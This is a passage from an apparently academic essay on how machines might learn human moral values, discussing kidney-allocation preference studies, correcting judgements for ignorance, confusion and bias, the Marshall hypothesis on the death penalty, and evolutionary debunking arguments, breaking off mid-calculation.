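Suppose Clara weighs all eight features in her first session, but by the fifth she decides almost entirely by the years of life a transplant would add. She may be worn out, since each session takes over twenty minutes and the pairs are much alike. Or the practice may have helped her see what she thinks matters. A machine should follow her first session if she is tired, but her last if she has a clearer view.

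Her choices are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which case is hers. Her speed wouldn't help much, because people answer quickly both when they have stopped thinking and when they have made up their minds. The researchers accept this and say that choices need to be supplemented with people's reasons.

A learner could let Clara rest for a week and ask again. If the other features affect her answers again, she was probably tired the first time. Preferring her rested answers would be another normative assumption, though an easy one to accept.

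For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people as they chose between kidney patients. Four changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant as they explained their view of it. One had said that a patient's working hours should not count, but then felt drawn to consider them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their decisions, and some said that more information might change their minds.

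The participant who came to believe that working hours mattered gave a reason, so the change looks more like learning than noise. The reason could still be a rationalisation, and the interviewer's request for reasons may have caused the change. A survey would have recorded only that the participant counted working hours in one answer and not in another.

Some apparent changes in values come from applying the same rule to different cases. Another participant gave more weight to time on the waiting list when the patients were otherwise similar. A model with one fixed weight for waiting time would seem to show a change in values whenever a session happened to include more such patients.

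### Hearing what others think

People also change their minds when they learn that others disagree. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, had 2,159 people each judge two everyday disputes from an internet forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. After giving a verdict and saying how confident they were, participants saw how the forum's users had divided, how certain each side had sounded, both, or neither. They then answered again, without having seen any arguments.

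| What participants saw | Changed their verdict or became less confident |
|---|---|
| Nothing about other people's views | 5.3% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% |
| How many people took each side | 15.9% |
| Both | 12.1% |

Among participants who saw only how many people took each side, 27.3% of the minority weakened in this way, compared with 7.9% of the majority. The information also made some people more confident. When participants saw both kinds of information, they were less likely to weaken if their own side was certain, but the other side's certainty no longer had a clear effect.

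This could be social pressure, although the survey was private and nobody had to face the majority. It could also be sensible, because if most people think you behaved badly towards your sister, you may have overlooked something, even if they don't tell you what. Chen and colleagues point out that their experiment doesn't show whether the revised verdicts were any better, and it measured only people's immediate reactions. But the result does mean that a developer who shows raters how others have voted will get different data, and will need to judge whether those data are better.

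### Is there a rational agent inside?

One response to this instability is to treat it as error and work out what the person would have said without it. Economists call this preference purification when they apply it to consumers' choices. A proposal to correct people's kidney judgements for ignorance, confusion and bias similarly relies on the assumption that a judgement will remain once the errors are gone.

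Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this amounts to treating a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists describe the shell's faults in detail, but they offer no psychological account of the agent inside and assume that it has consistent preferences.

In one experiment, students who had just been given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to part with it, while others who could choose between the mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference is hard to justify, but that doesn't single out either price as the mistaken one. In another experiment, workers choosing a free snack for the following week were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a chocolate bar rather than an apple, if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry. Again, the inconsistency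 doesn't show which snack they really preferred.

Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who is more likely to take a cream cake when the cafeteria displays it prominently. They give him Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and every published fact, and ask whether the position of the cake would stop affecting him. There is no obvious reason why it would, because he could calculate the calories perfectly and still be unable to work out how much to want the cake.

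They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. A household that overpays for identical electricity has made a mistake, because everyone can agree that cheaper is better. If Clara misreads a waiting time of seven years as one, a learner can similarly correct her. But if she prefers the mother when the screen lists dependants first and the man when it lists waiting times first, she may have made no factual error either time.

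The best reply is that purification doesn't need an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural from structural rationality. Roughly, procedural rationality concerns how someone reasons, and structural rationality concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Purifying Clara's preferences could then mean revising them to meet an external standard of consistency, without claiming that a perfect reasoner inside her already held the result.

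This deals with the implausible psychology, but it leaves open which consistent preferences to attribute to her. A student could become consistent by valuing the mug at $3.12 however the question was asked, or at $7.12, or at $5. People who chose the more expensive safety programme could likewise either change their choice or raise the price they were willing to pay.

Moral judgements may be easier to correct than tastes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends a form of purification, though Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in *‘On the Econ within’* that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. He thinks preferences are more like judgements than feelings, because people can give reasons for them. This is more plausible for decisions about who gets a kidney than for choices of cake. Joe might not mind that the display affects what he eats, but Clara would probably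 be appalled that the order of items on a screen had determined who got a kidney. She can reject that influence without knowing what she would have chosen without it.

A learner could accept what Clara says and infer nothing more. Infante and colleagues describe a cautious rule, from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, of respecting preferences that stay the same however the choice is presented and accepting that the rest are ambiguous. This rule would give a definite ranking for the easy kidney pairs, where people chose the same patient about 99% of the time, but none for the mother and the man. A hospital would still have to give the kidney to one of them. It could draw lots or ask Clara to think again, but it could not justify its decision by saying that she had preferred that patient all along.

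## Considered judgements: correcting for ignorance, confusion and bias

Clara would want to discount a choice between patients that depended on the order of items on a screen. Most people would also want to discount verdicts they gave when they were misinformed or exhausted, or had something to gain. Philosophers use the term "considered judgements" for moral judgements that people make in conditions that favour good judgement. If a learner could work out what people's considered judgements would be, it might avoid copying their mistakes without having to decide for itself what is right.

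### Rawls's conditions

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1951) first defined a competent moral judge. She needs only normal intelligence but must know the facts of the case and roughly how the world works. She looks for reasons on both sides, reconsiders when she hears new ones, and knows her own prejudices well enough to allow for them. She also imagines each of the conflicting interests as if it were her own. Rawls deliberately left her ethical beliefs out of the definition. He wanted to test moral principles against the verdicts of competent judges, and the test would be circular if only people who accepted the right principles counted as competent.

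Even a competent judge can sometimes decide badly, so Rawls also set conditions on the judgement itself. There is a sensible reason for each condition, but adopting it also builds an assumption into the learner.

| Condition on the judgement | Rawls's reason | What a learner assumes by adopting it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge has nothing to fear or gain from the verdict | Fear and partiality get in the way of justice | Favouring one's own interests is a distortion |
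| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one | People have had a chance to reflect on familiar problems | Experience is a better guide than detachment |
| The judge has looked into the facts and heard all sides | Without the facts, only luck produces a just decision | Verdicts should depend on these facts and interests |
| The judge feels certain | Verdicts that seem right to the judge are more worth studying than those that seem confused | Confidence is a sign of reliability |
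| Competent judges give the same verdict at different times and places | Nobody should trust a verdict on which competent people disagree | Agreement is a sign of reliability |
| The judge does not consciously apply an ethical principle | A principle can't be tested on verdicts that it produced | Intuitions are evidence in their own right |

Rawls's shorter 1971 account set aside verdicts that people give hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain.

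Rawls defended his conditions on the judge by arguing that intelligence, knowledge and an open mind help people find things out in any field. That is true, but while a chemist can check whether careful colleagues get better results, nobody can check whether calm people give better moral verdicts without already having a view about which verdicts are right. Anger often distorts judgement, yet someone who sees a guard beating a prisoner may grasp how wrong it is partly because she is angry. The demand for agreement would also rule out the verdict of an early opponent of slavery whose otherwise competent neighbours all disagreed with him. Each condition is therefore a normative assumption, although most are easy to accept.

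Applied strictly, the conditions would also exclude most of the data that value learners use. Participants in kidney surveys judge imaginary patients, and on the controversial pairs they disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier answers. Rawls could drop such cases because he wanted clear verdicts from which to work out principles, but a hospital needs help with those same cases.

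### From a survey to an ideal observer

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose keeping the hard cases and predicting what people would say about them in better conditions. They describe a transplant surgeon who had to get up at three in the morning and decide within minutes which of his patients would receive a dead donor's kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some of his patients more than others. Their method for helping someone like him has six steps:

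1. Researchers ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of patients should affect who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. They clarify the answers, remove duplicates, and add features that ethicists think relevant but participants may have overlooked.
3. They show the edited list to new participants, who can reject features or suggest others.
4. They build conflicts out of the accepted features, such as a patient with more dependants against one who has waited longer, and ask people to choose a patient or flip a coin.
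5. They fit a model to each person's choices.
6. They correct the model, so that it predicts what the person would choose if she were informed, unconfused and unbiased.

The researchers infer the weights from choices because people seem better at saying which features matter than how much each one matters. In preliminary surveys, the vast majority of participants said that race, religion, wealth and reliance on government assistance should not count. Almost all said that urgency, waiting time and the chance of success should count. They disagreed about mental health, criminal records and dependants.

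The surgeon could then compare his own choice with the prediction. He could be more confident if they matched, and if they didn't, he would have a reason to think again, or to consult the ethics committee if there was time. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want the doctor to make the decision, at least for the foreseeable future.

The sixth step draws on ideal observer theory, which holds, roughly, that we are justified in believing an act is wrong if and only if ideal observers would disapprove of it and of other acts of the same kind. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg require these observers to be informed, rational and impartial. The method needs only the claim that the observers' disapproval is evidence that an act is wrong, though some philosophers make the stronger claim that their disapproval makes it wrong. The method also leaves open whether ideal observers would care about consequences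 or rules, so researchers don't have to choose a moral theory before they start.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that correcting moral judgements for ignorance, confusion and bias helps people apply their own standards rather than imposing foreign values on them, because almost everyone criticises other people's moral judgements for these faults. They compare the corrected judgements to a speaker's competence in a language.

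This is convincing as long as the standards stay general. Two people can both oppose bias and still disagree about whether it is biased to prefer younger patients. The first three steps also produce a list that reflects what most participants think. If one participant sincerely believes that wealth should count, and the researchers remove wealth from her model, they are correcting her by other participants' standards. To apply her own standards, they would have to ask her which features she rejects.

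### Removing a bias, and how it comes back

Suppose the kidney judge with the invented weight of −0.9 for public assistance is called Irene, and she gave 0.1 for each year of life gained. Patient A would gain 15 years but was on assistance, so A scored 0.6. Patient B would gain 10 years and scored 1.0. Because A scored 0.4 less than B, Irene had about a 40% chance of choosing A.

Irene sees the −0.9 written down and disowns it. The researchers set it to zero, and the difference becomes

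0.1 × (15 − 10) − 0 × (1 − 0) = 0.5

The probability of choosing A is now 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or about 62%, so the correction has made A the more likely choice. Under the model, Irene still picks B about 38% of the time, because removing a bias does not change the randomness in her choices.

Researchers could instead hide the disowned feature from the start, so that it never affects her answers. But Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg warn that other features, such as postcodes, can reveal it indirectly. Suppose Irene sees where patients live, and knows that 70% of patients in A's district are on assistance and only 10% in B's. If she penalises each patient in proportion to that chance, the difference is

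0.5 − 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.5 − 0.54 = −0.04

and the probability of choosing A falls back to 49%. The penalty now also hits the 30% of patients in A's district who are not on assistance. And a model fitted to these choices would contain a weight for postcodes, which Irene has never disowned, because nobody has asked her about them.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest measuring any remaining bias by comparing, for example, how often black and white patients get a kidney when their other features are equal. The researchers then have to keep data on race to check that nobody is using it. The result also depends on which other features they hold equal. Patients with better doctors may be diagnosed earlier and so join the waiting list sooner, and a comparison of patients who had waited equally long would not reveal that advantage. But the researchers could not simply delete waiting time,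 because nearly everyone thinks it should count.

### Correcting for ignorance

To correct for ignorance, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg draw on an argument by Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the United States Supreme Court. In the 1972 case *Furman v. Georgia*, Marshall argued that Americans knew almost nothing about the death penalty, and that if they were fully informed they would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". He did not expect facts to change the minds of people who supported it as retribution. His prediction about informed people became known as the Marshall hypothesis. If it is right, an ordinary opinion poll is a poor guide to what a better-informed public would think.

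Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg overstate the result of a 1976 study when they write that it confirmed the hypothesis. For that study, *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*, Sarat and Vidmar questioned 181 randomly chosen residents of Amherst, Massachusetts. *Executing the Innocent* (Clarke, Lambert and Whitt, 2001) reports that each participant read one of four essays. One disputed the idea that executions deter crime, one covered discrimination, botched executions and years of waiting on death row, one combined the two, and one was on an unrelated topic. Support for the death penalty fell substantially, but the information did not lead a majority to oppose it.

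The most favourable result came from a study of 39 Canadian students, *Informed Public Opinion and Death Penalty Attitudes* (1981). The experimental group read a long essay and further material in the library, then met to discuss it. The share who opposed the death penalty rose from about 33% to 71%, but the researchers had not assigned students to the groups at random.

Much longer courses have usually had smaller effects. Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1991), in *Knowledge and death penalty opinion*, followed students in Alabama through 40 hours of classes. Afterwards, support for the death penalty had fallen a little, but most students still favoured it. Harmon, Falco and Taylor (2022), in *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition*, surveyed 122 students before and after a semester-long course that presented both sides. Their scores on a test of facts rose from 49% to 64%,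 but their average opposition rose only from 30.3 to 32.5 on a scale from 11 to 55. *Knowledge and Death Penalty Opinion: The Marshall Hypotheses Revisited* (2014) retested the hypothesis by comparing a death penalty class with another criminal justice class, and found no support for it.

The evidence better supports what Marshall said about retribution. Thomas, in *Eighth Amendment Challenges to the Death Penalty*, traced public support to a belief that executions deter crime and a belief that some acts deserve death even if it achieves nothing else. Evidence about crime rates is relevant only to the first belief. In the Amherst study, people who strongly endorsed retribution hardly changed their minds, while others changed considerably more. The Alabama students showed the same pattern. Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1990) found in *Influence of Knowledge on Reasons for Death Penalty Opinions*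 that a course had no significant effect on how much 71 students relied on retribution as a reason. The 2014 retest is a partial exception, because supporters who cared little about retribution didn't change their minds either.

People who cite deterrence to justify their view of the death penalty may not base that view on it. Clarke and colleagues cite a survey of 500 people in northern California, most of whom said they would keep their view of the death penalty if they turned out to be wrong about deterrence. Giving such people the facts would correct a belief they cite without addressing their actual reason for the view.

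A learner could use this pattern as evidence about people's values. If someone stops supporting the death penalty after learning the facts, their support probably depended on a false belief. Support that survives is more likely to reflect a value. But Marshall set aside the supporters whose minds the facts would not change, because he held that retribution alone was not a legitimate aim for society. That was a normative assumption, and without it his argument would have failed for anyone who thinks murderers deserve to die.

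Clarke and colleagues think he conceded too much, because a retributivist has to care whether the person executed is guilty. They gave a small convenience sample an essay about innocent people on death row. Most participants became less supportive of the death penalty, including many who had strongly favoured it at first, although few changed dramatically. In Harmon and colleagues' study, however, students who knew the facts about wrongful convictions were not significantly more opposed than those who didn't. The researchers suggest that students may accept such errors as inevitable, or trust DNA tests to prevent them.

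It is also unclear what counts as fully informed. The Amherst essays gave only the case against executions, so the drop in support could have come from hearing only one side. *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and Its Antithesis* (2010) gave 187 students information either for or against the death penalty. Opponents became less opposed, while supporters did not change significantly. Harmon and colleagues also mention a 1979 experiment in which information made both supporters and opponents surer of their views.

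According to Harmon and colleagues, several studies found that students who had changed their minds during a course tended to return to their earlier views in later years, though a class of 23 who had led their own discussions had not done so about a year later. If students reverted because they had forgotten the facts, a learning system should prefer the views they gave at the end of the course, but if they had only been agreeing with their teacher, it should prefer their later views.

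None of this refutes the method, which doesn't need informed people to reach any particular verdict. Researchers can give Irene no information, some or a lot, and record whether her choices change. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg add a useful safeguard, that she should see the new information as relevant. But the evidence on the death penalty suggests that her informed verdict may depend on which facts she hears, who presents them and when somebody asks her. If so, researchers would have to choose which of her possible informed verdicts to predict.

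### Corrections that go wrong

Bert, who finds mixed marriages repugnant, is a harder case than Irene because he stands by his bias. Suppose he is calm, has nothing to gain and has no false beliefs about the children of such marriages, but still says that race should count. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg can leave his judgement alone and train a machine on racism, or they can delete race from his model and give up the claim to be applying his own standards. Their survey would not necessarily help. They found broad agreement that race should not affect who gets a kidney, but a survey about marriage in Bert's town in the 1950s might have put race among the features that should count, and they accept that no survey can show which features really matter. An ideal observer would presumably disagree with Bert, but only because the theory defines the observer as impartial, a standard Bert rejects.

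People can also disown a feature they were using for a good reason. Irene might disown the −0.9 weight because it looks like contempt for the poor, when she was actually penalising patients who she thought couldn't afford the drugs they would need after a transplant. Setting the weight to zero would then also remove her concern about wasting a kidney.

It would be better to add "can pay for the drugs" as a separate feature and ask Irene to judge new pairs in which only some patients on assistance can pay. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose such experiments to find out, for instance, whether age matters to people in itself or only as a sign of how long a patient will live. If Irene's penalty moves to the new feature, she cared about waste. She may still decide that nobody should miss out on a kidney because they can't afford drugs, but she would then be rejecting her actual reason rather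 than a label that stood for it.

Confusion is the hardest of the three faults to identify. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest describing patients by three, six or nine features. If someone gives one feature great weight only when there are nine features, the extra detail may have confused her, and researchers could predict her choice from the simpler cases. They concede that it might be difficult to tell confusion from sensitivity to context.

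Suppose Irene favours patients with several children when she sees three features of each patient, but not when she sees nine. She may have lost track of some of the features. But if one of the nine is a conviction for child abuse, she may think that having children no longer counts in the patient's favour. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give this example to show how context can matter. If that is why she changed her mind, correcting for confusion would restore a preference she had good reason to drop.

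A researcher could replace the six extra features with trivial ones, such as the patient's favourite colour. If a patient's children still stop affecting Irene's answers, the amount of detail is probably responsible. If they stop affecting her answers only when the conviction appears, she is responding to the conviction. This test works when one feature cancels another. It works less well if Irene thinks no single feature should decide the matter once she knows nine relevant things about a patient. Her answers to the short descriptions would then be the misleading ones, although they are clearer and more consistent.

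### Filtering intuitions before a machine learns from them

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg collect ordinary judgements and then predict better ones. In *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024) would apply the corrections earlier, by collecting intuitions in controlled experiments designed to reduce bias. Researchers would then work out what reasons support those intuitions, and finally leave the remaining disagreements to politics.

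Cecchini and colleagues look for verdicts that are both automatic and confident, because confident moral judgements tend to be stable and so, they argue, are more likely to express people's core values. Their techniques for reducing bias come from psychology. Researchers can tell participants that the wording of a question may influence their answer, or that an issue is controversial, which makes them less overconfident. To weaken racial prejudice, researchers can show participants pictures of famous and admired African Americans.

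Looking for confident verdicts conflicts somewhat with deliberately making people less confident. Someone who was sure of her answer until she heard that others disagreed might no longer have an intuition by this definition. As with the forum users' verdicts, hearing about disagreement could also unsettle people with minority views more than those in the majority. These criteria would not exclude Bert's revulsion either, since it is confident and stable as well as automatic.

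The pictures might soften Bert's verdict, but Cecchini and colleagues describe the effect of such an environment as temporary. If he accepts a mixed marriage in the laboratory and condemns it again the next morning, researchers need a reason to prefer the first verdict. Cecchini and colleagues openly base theirs on normative assumptions. They say that reducing prejudice presupposes respect for human dignity, that reducing cognitive bias presupposes basic standards of rationality, and that what counts as a bias is partly debatable. They argue that researchers can't avoid such assumptions, because even describing a moral problem involves deciding which facts are relevant, and that it is better to rely on the settled norms of science and liberal democracy than on arbitrary, unexamined values. This position is more candid than claiming only to apply people's own standards, but Bert would have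 less reason to accept the result.

Ada could say only that selling unclaimed bodies was "just wrong". The proposal handles her case better than a learner that discards every judgement people can't defend. Cecchini and colleagues think an intuition can respond to good reasons that the person can't state, and they ask researchers to find those reasons and test them in discussion. The researchers might connect Ada's revulsion to respect for the dead. But they could presumably construct a principle for Bert too, so they would still have to judge which principle was any good.

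Some conflicts between intuitions would remain after these corrections. Cecchini and colleagues call a conflict between two intuitions reasonable if both are free of bias, both have compelling reasons behind them, and they favour different views of how an AI system should serve people who have to cooperate. Political debate should then find a compromise. Suppose Ruth wants the machine at the waterworks to leave the water alone, and her neighbour wants it to divert the water to the farm. Their disagreement may well be reasonable if Ruth values the distinction between causing harm and allowing it, and both should then get a say. But if her intuition comes from omission bias, the researchers should have filtered it out before the debate.

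## Intuitions shaped by evolution

Omission bias is a bias only by some standard, such as Ruth's own view that harm matters however it comes about. An intuition is evolved if natural selection made people more likely to have it, whether or not it fails any standard. Most people's disgust at rotten meat evolved, and it serves them well. Someone who rates the same wine higher when the label is French is biased, but people did not evolve a preference for French labels.

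Some philosophers think a moral intuition's evolutionary history can be a reason to distrust it. They offer debunking arguments, which hold that a belief lacks justification because its cause does not track the truth.

Suppose a flood has driven several hundred people into a school hall, where Frances is handing out blankets. She gives the first one to her daughter. She serves people from her own town before people from the next valley, and she keeps the migrant farm workers waiting longest, although everyone is equally cold. She would defend putting her daughter and her town first, but she hasn't noticed how she treats the farm workers. Natural selection may have contributed to all these preferences. A machine that has learned from her choices will take over in the morning, and its designers have to decide whether it should follow the same priorities.

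### The belief pill

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain debunking with a case inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief may still be true, and one species of baobab does grow wild there. But you have lost your reason for holding it, because the pill would have worked just as well if Australia had no baobabs.

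An evolutionary debunking argument puts natural selection in place of the pill:

1. Natural selection shaped a moral intuition.
2. Natural selection does not track moral truth.
3. Therefore the intuition is unjustified.

Even if the argument is sound, Frances may be right to put her daughter first, but her strong sense that she is right would not be evidence for it.

Global versions apply the argument to all of morality, or to all values. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), Joyce argued that people have a moral sense because it helped their ancestors cooperate, and that it would have helped them whether or not anything was really right or wrong. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Street used a similar argument against realism, the view that some truths about value don't depend on anyone's attitudes.

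Natural selection plausibly shaped people's moral intuitions. Almost everywhere, people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return a favour. Street points out that people could have thought the opposite, but creatures who saw kinship as a reason to attack would have left few descendants. In her account, selection favoured simple tendencies, such as a pull towards feeding one's young, rather than fully formed judgements, and culture and reflection then built on those tendencies. If humans had evolved like lions, whose males sometimes kill cubs that aren't theirs, human ethics would presumably look very different. Street accepts that the details of her account are speculative.

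Selection can't be the whole explanation if people also recognise good reasons. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares moral beliefs with mathematical ones. Evolution may explain why people can do mathematics, but an account of why a mathematician believes a theorem would be misleading if it left out the proof. Street agrees that reflection has greatly changed people's values. She replies that people can only test some of their values against others, so if selection distorted most of them, reflection relies on distorted values too.

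A realist could instead claim that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths, just as it favoured those who could see a predator. Street thinks this is bad science, because an ancestor who missed a predator could be eaten, but it is unclear what would have happened to one who missed an independent moral truth. A simpler explanation is that parents who judged that they should care for their children were more likely to do so, and so left more descendants, whether or not the judgement was true. Similarly, people who favoured their own group tended to help relatives and others who were likely to help them back. A realist who explained that tendency as a perception of moral truth would have to say that outsiders really matter less.

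In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the view that moral attitudes track moral facts against the three main objections to it. Other realists grant that selection did not track moral truth but think it could still have led people to true beliefs. For example, if pleasure is usually good, creatures that evolved to value it ended up with a true belief. This reply is coherent, but it relies on a belief about value that selection probably influenced, which is the kind of belief in dispute.

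The argument may also prove too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a philosophy class, describes a common response: if the argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. Whether people have reason to believe something, perhaps even the theory of evolution, would then depend on their attitudes, which many find absurd. Street thinks the argument can be extended this far.

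### Debunking some intuitions and keeping others

Moral philosophers have more often used debunking selectively, against intuitions they already doubted. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Peter Singer asked why people object to pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others but accept diverting a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. For most of human history, people could kill each other only at close range, so they may have evolved an aversion to doing that. Levers and trolleys are too recent to have produced a similar one. Singer thought the age of a method of killing had no moral importance, so he proposed discounting the aversion and keeping the judgement that five deaths are worse than one.

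Joshua Greene's *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014) generalised this strategy. Greene argued that quick emotional reactions tend to support deontological verdicts, on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences. He compared these reactions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well for familiar scenes and badly for unusual ones. Other selective arguments target partiality directly. According to these arguments, Frances should distrust her feeling that people close to her come first, and put the blankets where they do the most good.

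In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), Selim Berker objected that the science contributes very little to such arguments. Suppose experiments show that physical contact triggers the aversion to pushing. This discredits the aversion only if contact is morally irrelevant, and no experiment can establish that. Someone has to judge whether contact matters morally, and once they have, they no longer need to know how the aversion evolved or which part of the brain produces it. The participant who felt fooled by the boxcar stories needed no such knowledge to reject physical contact as a factor.

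Berker's objection seems right about what justifies the conclusion, but science can still reveal which features people respond to. Frances doesn't know that she keeps the farm workers waiting. She could learn this from a record of her choices, and then judge whether it should matter that they are migrants. A theory of why humans distrust outsiders might lead someone to look for the pattern, but would add little to her reasons for rejecting it.

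Evolutionary debunking is also difficult to limit to particular moral views. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, argues that using it this way is incompatible with the global argument, which threatens every value at once. Singer, for example, relies on the belief that suffering is bad, but that belief has an obvious evolutionary explanation too, since creatures that enjoyed breaking their bones would have been unlikely to survive. Kahane thinks that even if philosophers could resist the global argument, debunking would force a radical revision of people's values, rather than the modest correction its users intend.

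Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer replied in 2012 that selection would be unlikely to favour equal concern for all strangers, so this concern must come from reason. Their argument may protect the principle that everyone's good counts the same. But a machine could not work out what is good for anyone from this principle alone. To conclude that the blankets should go to the coldest people, it also needs the premise that being cold is bad for them, a belief that selection probably helped shape.

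### Intuitions trained by experience

Natural selection may have fixed less of people's intuitions than debunkers suppose. *The affective dog and its rational tale* (Railton, 2014) cites neuroscience research suggesting that the brain's emotional system learns flexibly rather than producing fixed responses to circumstances. Its main example is a fictional lawyer defending a man accused of murder. She has strong evidence but senses that she is losing the jury, so she drops her usual detached manner, speaks from the heart and wins. Her intuition is sound because she has spent years in court. Frances may likewise have learned, without putting it into words, that her daughter falls ill when she gets cold.

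Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, accepts much of this. He once suggested that the reaction against pushing a man off a footbridge was partly innate and specific to such acts, and now thinks learning plays the dominant role. But he denies that being learned makes intuitions trustworthy in difficult cases. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food will, under some conditions, keep pressing when it is full, because its training attached value to pressing the lever and it doesn't check whether it still wants the food.

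Greene thinks that good intuitions depend partly on good data, meaning experience of cases like the ones people will have to judge. In ordinary life, violence nearly always does harm, so people learn to recoil from it. Their experience has not prepared them for the footbridge story, in which violence has the best result.

People also need good training, which rewards the right responses. In Greene's view, intuitions usually serve people well in everyday dealings within a group, because neighbours punish lying and stealing. In conflicts between groups, the training is often bad. Someone whose friends reward suspicion of outsiders will learn to be suspicious, and a more sophisticated learner may learn it faster. Greene reworks Railton's example so that the prosecutor has the better feel for the jury, plays subtly on its racial fears and gets an innocent man convicted. He grants that people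 sometimes unlearn such prejudices. Many Americans changed their minds about same-sex marriage, plausibly because they discovered that they had gay relatives and friends.

*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* also argues that sophisticated learning is not enough, and that philosophers who appeal to their intuitions must give reasons to trust them. Frances has much better reasons to trust some of her intuitions than others. Her daughter has complained about Frances's mistakes for years, and her neighbours thank her or grumble. But she has hardly ever spoken to farm workers, so if she has misjudged what they need, nobody has told her.

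A learner could use Greene's two conditions without knowing anything about evolution, which helps because researchers can study a person's experience more easily than her ancestors' lives. But Greene defines good training as feedback that matches the values of whoever is doing the evaluating. Researchers who already know that farm workers matter as much as townspeople can conclude that Frances had bad training, but researchers can't use her training to find out whether farm workers matter as much.

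### If the aim is human values and not moral truth

A value learner may not need moral truth. If a value is a fact about someone's psychology, then Frances loves her daughter whatever caused that love, and a machine meant to serve her should take it into account. Kahane points out that evolutionary debunking arguments presuppose that there are objective truths about value. Without such truths, evolution could not have led our values away from them. A pill that made you *believe* baobabs grow in Australia would give you an unjustified belief, but one that made you *like* baobabs would only change your tastes.

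However, people often treat their moral verdicts as beliefs that could be wrong. Frances likes helping her town first, but she also thinks she ought to, and she might change her mind if she came to believe that natural selection gave her this conviction whether or not it was true. Dale and Saad note that people may want their values to reflect the best available evidence, or to defer to experts who take debunking seriously. If so, a machine that aimed only to satisfy human preferences would have to consider debunking arguments, because the people it served would want it to.

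Street responds to her own argument with constructivism, the view that moral truths depend on people's attitudes. In the version she uses as an illustration, Frances has a reason to do something if she would still think so in reflective equilibrium, after adjusting her judgements and principles until they fit together. Evolution supplied many of the attitudes Frances starts with, but on this view there is no independent truth that they could fail to match. Frances can still make mistakes. In Street's example, someone who thinks that belonging to an out-group is a reason for worse treatment is wrong if that judgement would not survive scrutiny in light of everything else he values.

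This seems to suit a value learner well, since it makes the truth about what Frances ought to do depend on her own attitudes. Dale and Saad reply that constructivism may not protect her values from debunking. Suppose that moral truths are whatever people's attitudes would settle on under full information, which includes the facts about how those attitudes evolved, and that someone believes wasting food is always wrong. If this person would give up the belief on learning those facts, then evidence for those facts is evidence that the belief is false, even though its truth depends entirely on attitudes. They add that constructivism is itself a claim about morality that is supposed to be true whatever anyone's attitudes are, so evolution might have misled the people who find it convincing.

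The food example matters more for value learning, because it doesn't rely on any moral truth beyond people's attitudes. But it works only if people would give up the belief. A parent can learn the biology of parental love and love her child no less. Researchers could test which values people would abandon on learning where they came from, much as they tested how facts about executions affect support for the death penalty. Those studies give little reason to expect large changes.

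### Choosing values for a machine

Developers of powerful AI systems face the alignment problem, which is how to make sure the systems act on appropriate values. Dale and Saad divide it into a normative question about which values those should be and a technical question about how to get a system to act on them. They think debunking complicates both.

If an argument showed that all human values are mistaken beyond repair, the normative question would be unanswerable, because developers would have nothing suitable to put into a machine. They might tell it to follow the true moral theory, whatever that turns out to be, but that decision would also rest on a value judgement and be equally suspect. Dale and Saad consider such global arguments the least plausible kind, since it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up such a large share of one's beliefs. Narrower arguments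 can still leave gaps. For example, if one undermined the belief that humans matter more than machines, developers might have no view left about how to weigh the two.

Debunking lowers confidence in a value without showing that the value is wrong, so developers also need a rule for acting under uncertainty. Suppose the machine in the school hall can give one thick blanket to a neighbour of Frances or two thin ones to two strangers. On a partial theory, the neighbour counts five times as much as a stranger, so the options are worth 5 and 2. On an impartial theory, they are worth 1 and 2. If the machine gives the partial theory a probability of *p*, the expected values are

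neighbour = 5 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

strangers = 2

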